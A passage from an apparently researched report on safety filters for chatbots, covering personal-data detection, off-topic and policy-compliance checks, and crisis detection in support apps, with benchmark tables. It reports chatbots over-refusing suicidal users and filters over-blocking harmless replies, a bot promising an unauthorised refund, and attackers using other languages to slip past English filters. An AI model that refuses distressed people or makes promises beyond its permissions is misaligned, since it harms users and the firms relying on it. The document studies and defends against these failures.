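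*SurrogateShield* (2026) describes Microsoft's Presidio as the current practice in large firms. Presidio detects personal data using patterns and a trained model for names. The paper also warns that using a cloud service to remove personal data means sending that data to another company first.

Context can matter for numbers too, because the same sixteen digits could be a card number or an order number. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) describes a small trained classifier from Cisco that uses the surrounding words to detect 12 kinds of identifier. Hsu and Berlin defined each kind and had GPT-5 Mini label 1.12 million training examples using those definitions. Under these definitions, "Your order number is 4111 1111 1111 1111" contains no card number, but "My credit card number is 1234-5678-9012-3456" does, even though the number fails the Luhn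 checksum. The classifier can therefore mask a mistyped card number that a checksum rule would leave visible.

Hsu and Berlin set a separate threshold for each of 12 kinds of identifier, so that the classifier wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations for each kind. At these thresholds, it found 97.6% of the card numbers in a public test set, compared with 68.5% for a larger model from NVIDIA. If 1% of a shop's chats contained a card number, about 91% of the chats flagged for card numbers would actually contain one. Across all 12 kinds, up to 1.2% of conversations could be wrongly flagged. The rate could be higher in a shop's chats, which contain more order and tracking numbers than general conversations.

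Hsu and Berlin found that the classifier caught at least 97% of card, social security and tax numbers in English and five other European languages, but only 65% in Hindi and Telugu.

Their classifier does not cover names or postal addresses. OpenAI's Privacy Filter does, but The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open-source model that strips personal data from text* reports that the filter struggles with text in other languages and that OpenAI recommends human review for sensitive uses.

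Conversations also contain less obvious clues to a person's identity. For *DialogPII* (Roller, Czehmann and colleagues, 2026), researchers created dialogues in 11 languages, including conversations with insurers about bills and policy changes, and labelled 19 kinds of information in them, such as jobs, family relationships and products. A filter that masks a customer's name could leave "I'm the only vet in the village", which also identifies the customer. Roller and colleagues do not claim that removing all 19 kinds of information would make a conversation anonymous.

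A language model can look for such clues, but it may flag too much. In *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026), a study of web pages linked from text messages, a language model flagged 1,916 pages as showing personal data, and reviewers confirmed 553 (29%). It also flagged 1,958 sets of data sent to such pages, and reviewers confirmed 148 (8%). Most of the false alarms in the second group were public information, such as company contact details, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore it. A shop's bot regularly gives out the shop's own phone number, so a fixed rule exempting that number is safer than an instruction to the model.

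Detecting an address in a reply is not enough to establish whether the customer is allowed to see it. A reply that confirms the customer's own delivery address can look identical to one that leaks a neighbour's. Ordinary code can check whose address it is by comparing it with the logged-in customer's account. Giving the bot access only to that customer's records is safer still, because it then has no one else's data to leak.

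### Off-topic requests

A firm may want its bot to decline unrelated requests because answering them costs money and can produce embarrassing replies, or medical or legal advice that the firm is not qualified to give. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) describes a classifier, developed at Singapore's Government Technology Agency, that judges whether a user's message is relevant to the bot's instructions. Because the classifier reads those instructions along with each message, it can serve many different bots. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, so a firm can build such a filter before it has any messages from real customers.

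The table compares this classifier with other methods. About half of the messages in the dataset were off-topic, so the last column shows roughly what precision would be if only 2% were.

| Method | Recall | Precision on the test | Precision at 2% off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 99% | 99% | 67% |
| GPT-4o mini as a separate judge | 99% | 95% | 28% |
| GPT-4o as the main model, told to refuse | 97% | 94% | 24% |
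| Similarity between the message and the instructions | 42% | 97% | 40% |

The similarity method turns the user's question and the bot's instructions into lists of numbers and measures how close the two lists are. It does poorly because a relevant question may share few words or ideas with the instructions.

The classifier would probably score lower with real customers, because GPT-4o wrote both the training and test messages. The tests were also mainly in English. A newer model than GPT-4o mini might raise fewer false alarms.

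An off-topic filter can also catch harmful requests unrelated to a bot's job. When Chua and colleagues paired harmful prompts with the instructions of randomly chosen bots, a second version of their classifier flagged 99% of the prompts in one public set. Such a filter would help less if someone asked a parcel firm's bot how to break into a parcel locker, because that question is related to the bot's job.

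Requests close to a bot's subject are harder to judge. In an example from *OffTopicEval* (2025), a user asks a children's nutrition bot which blood-test result confirms diabetes in adults. The subject is related, but the question is outside the bot's scope.

One solution is to let borderline questions through the first filter and handle them later. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes a bot for scientists who submit protein structures to a public database. The bot first uses a small language-model call to decline sales pitches, job applications and spam, but it allows greetings and questions about related scientific methods. If its documents don't answer a question, it says so and suggests another source or a human agent.

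This lenient approach suits most customer-service bots, since answering a stray question costs little and turning away a customer can lose a sale. Crisis detection should also take priority over the off-topic filter. Otherwise, a parcel firm's bot could treat "I'm going to kill myself" as off-topic and reply that it can only discuss parcels.

### Checking a promise against the rules

Many of a firm's rules are about how staff should do their jobs. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) includes a checklist for a bot that helps people recover their accounts. The bot must acknowledge a customer's worries, use at most one emoji per reply and transfer any question about something else.

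Suppose a shop gives refunds within 30 days of delivery, or within 90 days if the goods are faulty. A customer wants to return a working kettle that arrived 45 days ago, and the bot writes, "I've approved your $80 refund." The shop could check the reply with any of the three kinds of filter:

- A pattern rule flags any reply with "refund" near a dollar amount.
- A trained classifier flags any reply that promises a refund.
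- A policy-reading model receives the refund policy, the order record and the reply, and flags promises that break the policy.

The table shows what each filter would do if it worked as intended.

| Reply | Within policy? | Pattern rule | Trained classifier | Policy-reading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I've approved your $80 refund" (day 45) | No | Flags | Flags | Flags |
| "You'll have your money back by Friday" (day 45) | No | Misses | Flags | Flags |
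| "I can't refund the $80 after 30 days" (day 45) | Yes | Flags | Allows | Allows |
| "I've approved your $80 refund" (day 10) | Yes | Flags | Flags | Allows |

The trained classifier cannot distinguish a permitted promise from a forbidden one because it does not receive the delivery date. The policy-reading model can also apply the exception for faulty goods. Ordinary code should calculate the days since delivery and give the model the result.

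Code can also check the payment itself. Before the bot's refund command runs, a fixed rule can confirm that the order is recent enough and that the refund is no more than the customer paid. If the check fails, no money goes out, but the bot has still promised the customer a refund, and *Moffatt* shows that a firm may have to pay for such a promise. The shop should therefore hold back the whole reply until it passes the check.

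If a false promise costs the shop $80 and holding back a correct reply costs $5 in staff time, the threshold formula gives 5 ÷ (5 + 80), or about 0.06. The shop should hold a reply for review if it is at least 6% likely to break the policy.

The check also needs current information. The University of Sydney (2026), discussing an AI agent at the supermarket chain Woolworths, warns that a bot can give outdated prices if the step that ties its answers to reliable data is weak. A filter that checks those answers against the same outdated prices would miss the error.

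### How well models find the broken rule

Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLIBENCH*, tested whether language models can find broken rules in long customer-service conversations. The rules are of three types:

- **Universal rules** apply throughout a conversation, such as always showing empathy.
- **Workflow rules** set out the steps for a task, such as booking a flight.
- **Conditional rules** apply when something happens, such as transferring a customer who asks for a human agent.

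The researchers started with real firms' rules and used language models to write more. They then simulated conversations in which the agent followed altered versions of some rules, so they knew which replies broke the originals. They selected alterations that a language model had failed to notice, which makes the test harder than a random sample of mistakes. The 318 conversations average 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations.

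For each of the agent's replies, the model being tested had to name the rule that applied and decide whether the agent had broken it. In the table, "violations caught" includes violations for which the model named the wrong rule. A conversation is "fully correct" only if the model named the right rule and gave the right verdict for every reply. Each cell gives the results for healthcare, insurance and airline conversations, in that order.

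| Model | Violations caught | Conversations fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95%, 95%, 91% | 57%, 51%, 49% |
| GPT-5 | 78%, 84%, 81% | 28%, 30%, 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90%, 89%, 82% | 39%, 29%, 21% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15%, 27%, 20% | 0.2%, 2%, 3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26%, 32%, 28% | 2%, 2%, 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 89%, 87%, 89% | 46%, 39%, 51% |

A single mistake counts as a failure, as with SafePyramid's exact-match scores, so the rates of violations caught and false alarms are more useful to a firm that only wants an alert. On replies that followed the rules, Gemini 3 Pro named the right rule and gave the right verdict 88% to 92% of the time. Its false-alarm rate was therefore at most 8% to 12%, and probably lower, because some of the errors were correct verdicts with the wrong rule.

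GPT-5's most common error was choosing the wrong rule, which accounted for 57% of its errors on replies that followed the rules and 70% of the violations it missed. In one case, the agent said a polite goodbye after transferring a customer. GPT-5 correctly found no violation, but it cited the rule about transfers instead of the one about ending a call.

In its other errors, GPT-5 was either too strict with correct replies, for example when it required exact wording that the rules did not, or too lenient with violations, especially when the agent did something similar to what the rule required. In several airline conversations, the agent kept talking to a customer who should have gone to a human agent, as DPD's chatbot had with Beauchamp, and GPT-5 accepted this.

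Newer models have replaced the commercial ones in the table, so the best scores today are probably higher. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,400 airline examples with reasoning written by GPT-5. The fine-tuned model caught more violations than GPT-5 in all three industries, but the same process produced its training and test conversations, which probably raised its scores.

### Filters for harmful content and ordinary rules

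In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the filters a firm already uses for harmful content would also detect broken business rules. They used PolicyGuardBench, a set of about 60,000 pairs, each consisting of a rule and a record of what an AI agent did on a website. In one example, an agent shopping for a customer buys alcohol against instructions, adds too many cakes and spends over the $200 limit. About 42% of the pairs contain a violation.

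| Model | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 57.5% | 0.002 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 42.5% | 0.595 |
| ShieldGemma, 27 billion parameters | 55.6% | 0.183 |
| Qwen3-4B, a general model | 69.0% | 0.535 |
| PolicyGuard-4B, the same model after training on such rules | 90.1% | 0.876 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, a general model | 90.5% | 0.888 |

The Llama Guard scores are almost exactly what a filter would get without using the rules. A filter that flagged every pair would have an accuracy of about 42% and an F1 of about 0.6, similar to Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 2's scores are similar to those of a filter that flagged nothing, which would have an accuracy of about 58% and an F1 of zero.

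PolicyGuard-4B was about as accurate as the much larger Llama 3.3 and took 22.5 milliseconds per check, while Llama took 305. Neither could score much higher on this test, because people who relabelled a sample of the examples agreed with the original labels only 89.8% of the time. The test covers clicks and forms on websites, so it is better evidence about bots that act for customers than about what bots write in a chat.

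### Training a small filter for one rule

Some rules matter enough to deserve their own filter, but a firm may have few examples of anyone breaking them. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *BARRED*, describe a way to train a small model with a written rule and a handful of unlabelled examples:

1. A language model lists ways in which cases can differ, such as how a customer might rephrase a question.
2. It writes a borderline case that is meant to follow or break the rule.
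3. A second copy of the model argues that the intended label is correct, and two more act as judges.
4. If both judges agree with the label, the case joins the training set. Otherwise, the first model rewrites the case using their objections, and the process discards it if the rewrites keep failing.

One rule required a chatbot to send a fixed message if a customer repeated or rephrased a message three times. In a borderline case, a customer of a betting firm asked whether adding selections to a bet would increase the payout, and then whether this would decrease it. The judges disagreed about whether the second question was a repetition, so the model rewrote the conversation to make this clearer.

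Mazza and Levi trained models on 1,000 such cases for each rule. The table gives the models' accuracy on human-labelled items for two rules from DynaGuard's test set, the repetition rule and a rule against revealing employees' locations.

| Model | Repetition | Employee locations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, before training | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, after training | 96% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters, after training | 92% | 80% |
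| GPT-5-mini, reading the rule | 94% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, reading the rule | 89% | 77% |

GPT-5-mini, which also wrote and judged the training cases, did about as well as the best small model. The two-point gap on repetition is about three of the 158 test items. As with DynaGuard, the main benefit of the training is lower running costs, so a firm with few messages could use GPT-5-mini directly.

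In one test, leaving out the judges' debate lowered accuracy from 85% to 58%, because many of the cases had the wrong label.

### A bank's triage agent

*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a bot from the British bank NatWest that combines several of these checks. The bot asks customers about suspicious payments and sorts their cases into fraud, scams, disputes and those it cannot classify, so that each reaches the right team.

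A general filter from Amazon checks for harmful or manipulative content. The bank's own input filters block questions about its internal processes, requests for products the bot is not authorised to handle, and any message not in English. Filters on the replies check for invented information. A separate language model screens for customers who want to leave the chat or show signs of vulnerability, and directs them to a more suitable service, such as a specialist team's phone line.

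On about 3,000 simulated cases based on real customers, the version using GPT-5 classified cases 30.6% more accurately than the bank's older phone system. The hand-over check had precision and recall above 90%, but its tests used set trigger phrases, and a frightened customer may be less explicit. The input filters detected hate speech and attempts to manipulate the bot with more than 98% accuracy. If the error rate were the same for harmless and harmful messages, the filters would wrongly stop up to 2 in every 100 harmless messages.

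The ban on other languages shuts out customers who write little or no English, such as some recent migrants. It could also delay help for customers who write English well, such as a scam victim who pastes in the fraudster's message in Portuguese or switches to their first language when upset. If money is leaving their account, even a short delay can mean they lose more of it.

Attackers can use other languages to get around filters built for English, and the bank's testers tried this. Hsu and Berlin found lower recall in Hindi and Telugu, so a filter can also miss ordinary personal data in some languages. These are good reasons for the bank not to let the bot answer, but the customer should still get help.

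Atreya and colleagues do not report how many customers the language rule affects or what happens to them after a block. The rule can also prevent the hand-over of vulnerable customers. If the language filter runs first, a scam victim's message in Polish never reaches the model that looks for signs of vulnerability. The bank could instead hand over customers who write in another language, and reply in that language with the number of a phone line that offers an interpreter. Counting these hand-overs by language would show which languages to test next.

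## Emotional support: telling distress from danger

A bank's bot can pass a distressed customer to a specialist team, but most conversations in an emotional-support app are about distress, and users need to be able to talk about suicide, trauma and despair. A filter that reacted to those subjects would interrupt the people the app is for. The filter has to allow these conversations and still detect when someone is in immediate danger.

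### What counts as danger

MindGuard, a pair of classifiers that Farinhas and colleagues trained at Sword Health, sorts each user message into one of three categories that clinical psychologists helped define.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Safe | Stress at work; depression without suicidal thoughts; past trauma with no sign of current risk; "I'm drowning in work" |
| Self-harm | "I want to end it"; questions about methods; a past attempt linked to current suicidal thoughts |
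| Harm to others | Threats against a particular person; talk of getting a weapon; current abuse or neglect of a dependant |

People can use similar words for a metaphor, a past event and a current intention. "This job is killing me" is a metaphor, "I tried to kill myself when I was 19" describes the past, and "I've been thinking about killing myself tonight" expresses current intent. Farinhas and colleagues argue that general-purpose filters often treat the last two alike because developers built them to detect sensitive subjects. A past attempt can also become evidence of present danger. If the user who mentioned the attempt at 19 adds "and it's starting to feel like that again", the filter needs both messages to assess the risk.

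"Safe" here means only that the conversation should continue as normal. The category includes severe depression. In MindGuard's training data, it also includes a wish to be dead without any intent or plan, if the person has strong protective factors such as close family support.

Other clinicians draw the line differently. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) uses four levels of severity, and the highest covers suicide attempts "past or imminent". A message about an attempt many years ago could therefore count as safe under MindGuard's definition and belong to the highest level under this one. An app's operator has to decide how to classify such cases before measuring any filter, because flagging the message would be correct under one definition and a false alarm under the other.

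### How a refusal can do harm

Chatbots have often responded to a crisis by ending the conversation. The psychiatrist John Torous told the publication Crisis Now that a chatbot usually answers a suicidal user with "Don't talk to me, go somewhere else". Some companies have since changed their approach. HMP Global's *Behavioral Health AI Safety* (2026) quotes Google's clinical director, Megan Jones Bell, as saying that simply shutting such conversations down "could do more harm than good". Google's Gemini app now shows crisis hotlines more prominently without fully disengaging.

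The clinical argument is that suicide prevention depends on keeping the person talking and connecting them with help. A refusal does neither.

In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) measured how often eight language models refused to engage with about 3,200 social media posts on suicide and self-harm. They used another model, GPT-5-nano, to judge whether each reply engaged with the post and to check it for 29 faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving wrong information. A reply that only told the person to seek help elsewhere counted as a refusal.

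Phi-4-mini refused 21% to 28% of posts, depending on the dataset, and Llama 3.1 8B refused 10% to 19%. Both are small, older models. Most of the other models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, hardly ever refused. However, an operator can reintroduce refusals by adding a filter that blocks every message about self-harm, even when the main model would have replied well.

Models that engage with the person can still give faulty replies. On posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, the share of replies with at least one fault ranged from 18% to 64% across models. The researchers then told the models which suicide-related themes a classifier had detected in each post. Llama 3.1's refusal rate fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but its share of faulty replies rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Three other models also got significantly worse, and none got significantly better. On posts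 from X, a self-harm label similarly raised Gemma 3's rate of inaccurate information from 14% to 63%. The errors included irrelevant support services and unsuitable advice to escalate.

Models did much better when given a protocol, written with clinicians' help, for acknowledging the person's distress, asking about immediate safety and suggesting support. With both the labels and the protocol, only 2% to 3% of replies to the r/SuicideWatch posts had a fault. The improvement may look larger than it is, because the same research group developed both the protocol and the list of faults. Even so, a filter that sends the main model only the flag "this user is suicidal" could make the reply worse, so the operator should send instructions with it.

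Goel and colleagues also looked for the cause of the refusals. Without using any examples about suicide, they found a pattern of activity inside each model that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The same pattern predicted which disclosures Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 would refuse. Suppressing it removed most refusals but increased faulty replies in five of six comparisons. The models seem to refuse people in distress partly through the same mechanism that makes them refuse requests for malicious code.

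Some refusals are still right. If a user asks how to kill themselves, the app should withhold the method and keep talking with them about why they asked. Neither Goel and colleagues nor Farinhas and colleagues followed real users after a refusal, so how much harm refusals cause is unknown.

### A word list against a language model

In typed messages, it is hard to tell suicidal intent from other talk about suicide. Bloom and colleagues, whose study of teenagers' phones supplied two of the base rates used earlier, give these lightly altered examples. "Kms" means "kill myself" and "kys" means "kill yourself".

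| Entry | What the teenager is doing |
|---|---|
| "missed the bus kms" | Joking |
| "he told me to kms" | Reporting abuse |
| "please don't kys" | Supporting a friend |
| "2 years since my last suicide attempt!" | Marking an anniversary |
| "thinking about kms please help me" | Asking for help now |

The researchers adapted word lists from crisis text lines and online therapy, adding the slang and abbreviations that teenagers use. They compared these lists with GPT-4o mini, which was given a few examples in its prompt. The test set had 171,468 entries from 22 high-risk teenagers, and staff had marked 749 of them (0.44%) as related to suicide. The last column is calculated from the recall and precision.

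| Filter | Recall | Precision | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list for teenagers | 86% | 57% | About 490 |
| GPT-4o mini | 86% | 36% | About 1,150 |

The list found as many of the suicide-related entries as GPT-4o mini did, with fewer than half the false alarms. GPT-4o mini tended to mistake other talk of death for talk of suicide. The list had an advantage, because the researchers had refined it on other entries from the same kind of user, while the model had only its prompt. Two older word lists, which nobody had adapted for teenagers, did worse than both the list and the model.

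Bloom and colleagues did not test GPT-4o mini on the younger, lower-risk children, among whom the list's F1 fell to 0.40.

A filter also has to distinguish current suicidal intent from other mentions of suicide. In one high-risk group, about half of the list's flags had nothing to do with suicide. Of the rest, only 14.5% sincerely expressed the writer's own current, active suicidal thoughts or behaviour, which is roughly one in 13 of all flags.

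The researchers then asked GPT-4o mini to pick out the sincere, current, first-person entries from the 8,247 that the list had flagged. It found 65% of them with a precision of 34%, and had trouble telling "missed the bus kms" from "thinking about kms". A support app could not rely on a model that misses 35% of these entries.

GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and a current model would probably recognise more of the jokes. But it would still see only one side of each conversation, because the researchers collected only what the teenagers typed. When someone types "kms" and nothing else, even trained staff can't tell what it means. A support app's filter has an advantage because it can read both sides of the chat.

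Jokes about suicide may be a weaker sign of risk than sincere statements. Teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour were much more likely than others to write sincere statements of current intent (odds ratio 3.3), but about as likely to joke about suicide (odds ratio 0.98). This supports letting jokes through without an alarm, but it does not prove that they are harmless, because nobody yet knows which kinds of message come shortly before an attempt.

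### Filters built for mental health

Verily, a health company, instead wrote detailed clinical instructions for a GPT model, which makes its filter a policy-reading model. The filter decides whether a message shows a crisis and then identifies the type, such as suicide, psychosis, abuse or an eating disorder. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* compares it with two general-purpose filters on 1,800 simulated messages from Verily and 794 human-written messages from Aegis, a public NVIDIA dataset.

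| Filter | Recall, Verily's set | False-positive rate, Verily's set | Recall, Aegis | False-positive rate, Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's filter | 99.0% | 0.8% | 98.2% | 14.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 41.9% | 0.1% | 88.2% | 10.1% |
| NVIDIA's NemoGuard | 75.9% | 24.4% | 90.7% | 11.4% |

The results on Verily's set provide little evidence of whether filters can tell distress from danger. The harmless messages were about topics such as appointments, insurance and lab results, so a filter could do well by separating administrative messages from emotional pain. About 91% of the crisis messages stated the risk explicitly. OpenAI's low recall is also partly due to its categories, which do not cover every type of crisis on Verily's list.

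On Aegis, a harder test, Verily's filter wrongly flagged one harmless message in seven. If 2% of messages showed a crisis, 72% of the messages it flagged would be real crises at the error rates from Verily's set, but only 12% would be at those from Aegis. The two general filters would do about as badly, at 14% to 15%. But Verily's filter missed only 1.8% of crises, compared with 9.3% for NVIDIA's filter and 11.8% for OpenAI's. NVIDIA's filter may have had an advantage on Aegis because NVIDIA had trained it on some of the messages.

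MindGuard's test is closer to what a support app needs. Licensed psychologists played patients in long conversations with Sword Health's own chatbot, so the safe messages include plenty of sadness and fear. The table shows each filter's false-positive rate when its threshold is set to catch 90% of the unsafe messages, and how many of the 1,092 safe messages it would wrongly flag.

| Filter | False-positive rate at 90% recall | False alarms |
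|---|---|---|
| MindGuard, 8 billion parameters | 3.1% | 34 |
| MindGuard, 4 billion | 4.1% | 45 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 6.6% | 72 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion | 8.4% | 92 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 71.3% | 779 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 82.2% | 898 |

MindGuard probably leads because of its training data. Farinhas and colleagues wrote about 300 scenarios with clinical experts and used language models to turn them into conversations. GLM-4.6, a general language model, wrote the patients' 5,812 messages and later labelled them. Many of the safe messages deal with trauma, depression or metaphors about death, and general filters tend to misclassify such messages.

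The results for gpt-oss-safeguard may understate what it can do. The researchers took each filter's score from the probability it gave to the word "unsafe" in its answer. Models that reason before answering, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, tend to give scores near zero or one, which leave little room to adjust the threshold.

The test had only about 42 unsafe messages, so a measured recall of 90% could be off by about nine percentage points in either direction, and the ranking of the best four filters is uncertain. The researchers also set each threshold using the test messages. An operator has to choose a threshold before the real messages arrive, so they will probably get a slightly worse result.

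In a second test, a language model played patients who started with everyday worries and then revealed a crisis. With GLM-4.6 as the therapist and no filter, 25.1% of these conversations continued without any safety response. Adding the smaller MindGuard reduced this to 7.6%, and adding the largest gpt-oss-safeguard to about 14%. GLM-4.6 also judged the results and had labelled MindGuard's training data, so the test may favour filters that classify danger as it does.

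Verily and Sword Health each tested their own product on data they had made or selected themselves. Their results can't be compared because they used different tests and definitions.

Sword Health's newer system, from Areias and colleagues, adds a reasoning model that rechecks each flagged message and clears those that are metaphorical, exaggerated or about past events. Together, the two filters had a recall of 88% on both human-written messages from Aegis and Reddit posts from another public set, with false-positive rates of 2% and 6% respectively. Verily's filter caught more on Aegis but raised about seven times as many false alarms. The comparison is rough because the two companies used different selections from Aegis, but it suggests that Sword Health gave up some recall to interrupt fewer people.

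### Trained classifiers against newer language models

A small trained classifier can beat a general language model if it has enough examples. Kallstenius, Duvernoy and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble of Domain-Specific Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, trained one on 42,622 social media posts to recognise nine categories, including depression, stress and suicidal thoughts. It relied on how often words and pairs of words appeared. On 2,000 posts from the suicidal category, the filters missed:

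| Filter | Share missed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini with a prompt | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | 9.1% |
| Trained classifier | 2.0% |
| Classifier and fine-tuned model combined | 1.9% |

The combined filter weighted the classifier's probabilities at 60% and the language model's choice at 40%, then added them. When the two models disagreed, the filter used the classifier's choice only if the classifier gave it a probability at least 67 percentage points higher than it gave the language model's choice. Combining the models improved overall accuracy, but the difference on suicidal posts was too small to distinguish from chance.

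These results are weak evidence about danger, because the labels came from the forum where a post appeared or from what its author said about themselves. Someone who posted in a suicide forum because they were worried about a friend could be labeled suicidal. The classifier may have learned each forum's vocabulary, which would not help it in a private chat. GPT-4o mini could learn that vocabulary only once the researchers fine-tuned it, and its misses then fell by almost three quarters.

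Krishnan and colleagues tested newer models on a question that matters more to a support app, which is how serious the danger is. A psychiatrist read 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch and gave each one a level:

1. **Indicator:** no sign of personal risk, as when someone asks how to help a friend.
2. **Ideation:** hopelessness or a wish not to exist, without a plan.
3. **Behaviour:** active suicidal thoughts with signs such as considering a method or having the means.
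4. **Attempt:** a past or imminent attempt, or an acute crisis.

The language models received the psychiatrist's definitions. OpenAI's moderation service returns only scores, so the researchers chose thresholds to convert the scores into levels. The table's middle column gives the average F1 over the four levels, and the last column gives the F1 for separating the two higher levels from the two lower ones.

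| Filter | F1, four levels | F1, high against low |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.562 | 0.836 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.520 | 0.773 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.505 | 0.789 |
| Classifier using MentalBERT, an encoder trained on mental health posts | 0.487 | 0.818 |
| Classifier using word frequencies | 0.400 | 0.858 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.395 | 0.860 |

The last column makes the moderation service look better than it is. About 65% of the posts belong to the two higher levels, so a filter that flagged every post would score 0.79. The service also tended to choose the highest level, where it put 69 of the 123 "behaviour" posts and 21 of the 54 "ideation" posts. An app that acted on those ratings would treat many people as if they were about to die.

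Here the language models graded severity better than the trained classifiers, the reverse of what Kallstenius and colleagues found. A likely reason is that each classifier had only about 410 posts to learn from, including about 43 at the "ideation" level. The classifiers based on word frequencies never chose that level.

Every filter did worst on the "ideation" level, where the best F1 was 0.32. This weakness is serious because that level marks the boundary between general despair and suicidal thoughts. Even with good definitions, a current language model often gets that boundary wrong, at least when judging from a single post.

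Haiku 4.5, a small model, did better than the larger or newer models Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. It took 0.56 seconds per post and cost $1.05 per 1,000 posts, against $7.13 for Fable 5. Telling Haiku to reason first lowered its four-level score from 0.562 to 0.435 on these long, rambling posts, but raised its accuracy from 72% to 77% on 405 short statements written by clinicians. Chat messages are usually short but depend on a long conversation, so an operator should test with and without reasoning.

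The language models had an advantage because the psychiatrist who labelled the posts also wrote the definitions in the models' prompt. Their scores therefore partly measure how well they follow that psychiatrist's judgement. Two other psychiatrists checked 20 of the posts and never differed from the original label by more than one level, but the other 496 labels come from the first psychiatrist alone.

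### Clinicians' rules against a model's judgement

A filter can also check whether the chatbot's reply meets clinical rules. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) defines four such rules, developed with two trainee clinical psychologists. A reply must give a crisis number when there is a crisis signal or the conversation is about self-injury. It must suggest professional help if the person's distress or difficulty coping is at least moderate. It must not give doses or instructions for a medicine it names, and it must not encourage self-harm or disordered eating.

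Their hybrid filter divides the work between a language model and ordinary code:

1. Llama 3.3 70B reads the user's message and the reply, and answers questions such as "Does the message mention a lethal means?"
2. A pattern rule checks whether the reply contains 988 or 911, the US crisis and emergency numbers.
3. Code applies the clinicians' rules to these 16 facts, and then passes the reply, adds a line suggesting professional help, or replaces the reply with a fixed message.

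The crisis rule, for example, is:

alarm = (crisis signal OR self-injury) AND NOT (988 or 911 in the reply)

The researchers compared this filter with the same Llama model given the full text of the rules and asked to judge each reply directly. Of 294 replies, 65 already contained 988 or 911, but the model flagged 55 of those for lacking a crisis number. When asked whether those 55 replies contained a recognised crisis resource, it correctly answered yes for 54. It could find the number but didn't use that fact when applying the rule. Letting it explain its reasoning only reduced the errors from 55 to 54.

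The hybrid can't make this mistake because code checks for the number. An operator could give a judge the same protection by running the text match first and skipping the question if the number is there. The list of numbers also has to fit the user's country. With this list, the check would reject a reply that gave a British user only a British helpline.

The judge was better than the hybrid at recognising when no crisis number was needed. Of 81 labelled cases that did not break the crisis rule, the judge wrongly flagged 28.4% and the hybrid 48.1%. Each missed 2 of the 13 real violations. In 50 plainly harmless conversations, the judge blocked 4 replies and the hybrid blocked 22.

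Most of the hybrid's over-blocking comes from how it handles uncertainty. If the language model can't determine a fact, the code defaults to the more dangerous answer. The researchers measured the effect on 500 health questions that sound risky but that most safety models had classified as harmless. After they revised the rules and the wording of the questions put to the language model, the share of replies blocked rose from 6.0% to 16.0%. In 56 cases, the model could no longer determine whether the user was in acute distress, so the code defaulted to a crisis and blocked the reply. Another 364 replies gained a line about professional help, nearly always because a fact was unknown. Only 56 of the 500 replies went through unchanged.

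| If a fact is unknown | Result for the 500 replies |
|---|---|
| Assume danger | 80 blocked, 364 with a line added, 56 unchanged |
| Assume no danger | 24 blocked, 5 with a line added, 471 unchanged |
| Ask a person | 431 sent for review |

The two clinicians saw these drawbacks and chose to keep assuming danger. The researchers have no evidence that this catches any crisis the other options would miss. When it is unclear whether a user is in danger, assuming so is reasonable if the filter only adds a phone number, but replacing the whole reply can do the harm described earlier.

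The hybrid's advantage is that staff can trace a mistake to its source. The researchers found that the rewording, rather than the new rules, had caused almost all the extra blocks. When one clinician decided that self-injury should always require a crisis number but disordered eating alone should not, the researchers added the rule and used a program to prove that the exception held for every possible combination of facts. The proof covers only the rules, so the system can still make the wrong decision if the language model gets a fact wrong.

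Llama 3.3 also dates from 2024, and a newer model might make fewer mistakes when judging and when reading facts. Lyu and colleagues tested no other judge. The hybrid took 14 seconds per reply and the judge took 4, so both would need a faster model for live chat.

### Which filter for which part

None of these studies tests every kind of filter on the same conversations, so the choices in the table are based on separate and sometimes weak comparisons.

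| Part of the job | Best choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Find any mention of suicide in a large volume of text | Word list adapted to the users' slang | Most flags are not about current intent |
| Notice present danger during a chat | Trained classifier that reads the earlier messages | Few unsafe examples in the tests |
| Judge how serious the danger is | Policy-reading model with clinicians' definitions | Often confuses despair with suicidal thoughts |
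| Check that a reply gives a crisis number | Pattern rule | Needs a list for each country |
| Decide what a reply must contain | Clinicians' rules, applied by code | Wrong or unknown facts lead to wrong decisions |

A small operator without training data could also use a model that reads a written policy, such as Haiku, to detect danger. Haiku takes half a second, which is fast enough for many chats, and clinicians can change the policy's definitions without retraining the model. An app with many users and clinicians to label its conversations has more reason to train a classifier.

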